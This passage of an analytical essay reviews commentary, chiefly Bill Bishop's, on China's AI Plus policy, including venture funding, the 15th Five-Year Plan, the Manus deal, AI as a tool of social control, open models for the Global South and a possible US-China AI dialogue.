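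Singer reached a similar conclusion, giving most weight to the shortage of venture capital. He also cited the property slump, weak consumer confidence and US export controls, and he expected slow growth and local government debt to limit public funding. Hospitals, for example, need months or years of development before AI works with their routines, and he saw few investors willing to wait that long. He reported that venture funding for Chinese AI startups had fallen by nearly half in early 2025, with $4.7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest in a decade. This doesn't fit well with Sheehan's data, which show $5.7 billion for 2025 up to early September, roughly on course to match 2024. The two figures must cover different things. Funding was clearly weak, but it is uncertain whether it was still falling.

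Trivium called the directive "a big deal" but had doubts about how fast it would work. Beijing wants big state-owned companies to lead, yet in a 2022 survey only 4.5% of their executives said digital transformation was meeting expectations. Chinese consumers, however, already use digital services for almost everything and could take up AI quickly. So China might reach its penetration targets through phones and cars well before AI raises industrial productivity much.

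Sheehan also set out the case for optimism. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong are in better financial shape than most places and could try things out for the rest of the country. The directive gives officials political cover to experiment, and might lead courts to let AI companies use more copyrighted data. He still leaned towards pessimism, because he expects such plans to have most of their effect within about two years. If China does spread AI quickly over the next decade, he wrote, he would credit an economic recovery, cheaper technology and Chinese entrepreneurs. That makes his view of the plan hard to disprove, since fast adoption wouldn't count against it.

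In his public comments from August 2025, Bishop did not discuss local budgets, venture capital or the difficulty of putting AI to use. He may have discussed them for paying readers on 27 August. He used "ambitious" to describe the goals, without predicting the results.

### Money and trust in 2026

In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee endorsed AI Plus in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Personal Learnings' *Sinocism*, an anonymous index of Bishop's newsletter, reports that in his 28 October issue he called the recommendations an important document that everyone should read, and saw them as a sign that the leadership was preparing for a long struggle with the United States. That would be consistent with his view since 2017, though the wording may be the index's.

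The finished 15th Five-Year Plan came out in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) pointed out that it was the first five-year plan since the US and its partners restricted chip exports, although Beijing's high-tech ambitions go back decades. It was also the first major national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The previous August, Trivium had warned that China might take up the idea if the rest of the world kept talking about it.

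The new plan has large sums behind it. Gruzer (2026), in *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*, lists a state venture fund of 1 trillion RMB for AI, robotics and other new technologies. That is several times what private investors put into Chinese AI in 2021, the peak year. The fund weakens Singer's argument that public money would be too tight to fill the gap. It does less to address Sheehan's point that the best Chinese startups usually try to avoid government money and the paperwork that comes with it.

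On 28 April 2026 the Politburo held its regular spring meeting on the economy and called for AI Plus to be "fully implemented". In *April Politburo meeting; Manus mess; Hostile foreign forces encouraging "lying flat"*, Bishop (2026) noted that the same sentence included "new forms of the intelligent economy" and better AI governance. He also noted that computing networks were on a list of infrastructure projects, alongside water and electricity. He didn't say what difference he expected this to make.

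In the same readout, the Politburo singled out overdue payments to companies when it discussed local government debt, and Bishop concluded that this "must be a very significant problem now". Unpaid bills were among the signs of local poverty that made Sheehan doubt AI Plus. The evidence was a few paragraphs below the AI Plus passage, but Bishop treated it as a separate matter.

The day before the meeting, the NDRC had ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents based in Singapore, according to Asia Society's *China blocks Manus deal*. Reuters reported that neither company had sought Chinese approval. Bishop found that remarkable and thought it made the order more justifiable, but he also wrote that the order sent "a chilling message to PRC entrepreneurs and investors". However, the show notes for that week's Sharp China, a podcast he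 co-hosts, suggest that fears of chilled innovation "may be slightly overstated".

The Manus order could affect whether AI Plus attracts private money, because founders and their backers have less reason to take risks if Beijing can cancel a sale to a foreign buyer after the fact. One case can't show how much investment China will lose, especially when the companies seem to have skipped a required step.

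### AI as a tool of control

The Politburo held a study session on governing the internet on 28 November 2025. In *Hong Kong fire; Politburo study session on strengthening Internet governance; Japan-China*, Bishop (2025) saw "a marked shift" in how the leadership thinks about AI. He thought it had previously seen AI as a frontier industry to regulate, and that Xi was now treating it as a working tool of social control. He pointed to Xi's instruction that officials use AI to "understand public opinion" and govern more predictively, which he read as a mandate for the internet regulator and security agencies to speed up AI censorship and surveillance.

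CSET agreed with much of this. In the introduction to its translation of Xinhua's readout, *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance*, it judged that Xi sees AI more as a help than a threat to Party control of the internet.

Bishop's account of the purpose is convincing, but it is doubtful that there was a shift. The State Council's AI Plus directive, issued three months earlier, had called for AI in "public security early warning" and for "precise identification of information" online, which Trivium took to mean censorship. The 2017 plan had a similar passage on social stability, and Bishop had put the word "panopticon" above his first item about that plan. The change by November was that Xi was giving the instruction at a Politburo session devoted to the internet.

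### Open models and the Global South

On 21 May 2025, three months before the AI Plus directive, Bishop gave his view of China's open-source models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths* (Bishop, 2025). He thought DeepSeek had given China an excellent model to offer free to most of the world, which he believed "does not really care about Chinese data collection and narrative shaping". He thought the model could become a more powerful channel for Chinese influence than almost any other.

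Bishop suggested that the leadership might see a chance for a global version of "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao's strategy of winning rural China first and closing in on the cities from there. Here the countryside is the Global South. He also said the plan could fail because China would be unable to make enough chips even for its own market for several years. The US could therefore win by supplying the world with better chips and better free models.

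The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng also uses the phrase, in *China's AI Strategy*, for the way open models draw foreign developers and poorer countries towards China. That shows the idea circulates among some Chinese academics, though not that Xi shares it. The AI Plus directive is better evidence. The State Council uses it to call for open-source projects with "international influence" and for help in building AI capacity in the Global South. The directive doesn't mention encirclement, but the policy is close to what Bishop had guessed.

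In his December issue, Bishop also warned about using these models. He quoted an article by Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's municipal propaganda department, who wants developers to train models on approved "mainstream corpora" so that official values are "embedded throughout them". Bishop thought this gave American companies and regulators reason to be "even more cautious" about Chinese open-source models. The article shows what a propaganda official wants, but Bishop cites no tests in that issue of whether the models people download have been shaped this way.

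His May 2025 reading looked stronger by July 2026. On 16 July, Bishop reported in *WAIC; Another order for AI; Kimi's new model* (2026) that China's foreign minister had signed an agreement with representatives of 29 countries to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Bishop also highlighted a statement from a state television account that China wants to explore "another order" for AI. The next day Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, warned of "new historical injustices" from unequal access and urged countries to seize the opportunity of open models, according to Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026).

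Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, saw a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She wasn't yet convinced that the new organisation would achieve much, because China's earlier attempts to create similar bodies had rarely succeeded. She also wanted to see a broader membership.

She also raised two difficulties missing from Bishop's argument in May. Bigger models cost more to train, which tempts Chinese companies to keep them closed and charge for them. More capable models are also more dangerous to release. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reported growing speculation that regulators would stop open releases on safety grounds, though Xi's speech suggested they wouldn't yet. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in the DigiChina forum that Xi had spoken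 of "loss of control" over AI for the first time, but she was unsure whether he meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. If Beijing does restrict its best models, the free offer to the Global South will be worth much less, however many chips China can make.

### A possible dialogue with Washington

Safety is also one of the few AI subjects on which the two governments might talk. According to a background note from Fudan University, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, that they were considering an official AI dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. When the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios joined the trip, Bishop wrote in Sinocism that this was "interesting for any AI discussions". He noted that Kratsios had just issued a memo on "adversarial distillation", or training a model on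 a rival's outputs, which Washington accuses Chinese companies of doing. His remark suggests that he expected the Americans to raise complaints alongside any discussion of shared risks.

The dialogue was still taking shape in July. On 31 August, Bishop (2026) listed "Signals for PRC-US AI dialogue" among the day's items in *The disaster in Nepal and Tibet; Xi at the SCO; Supporting consumption*, but only paying subscribers can read that item.
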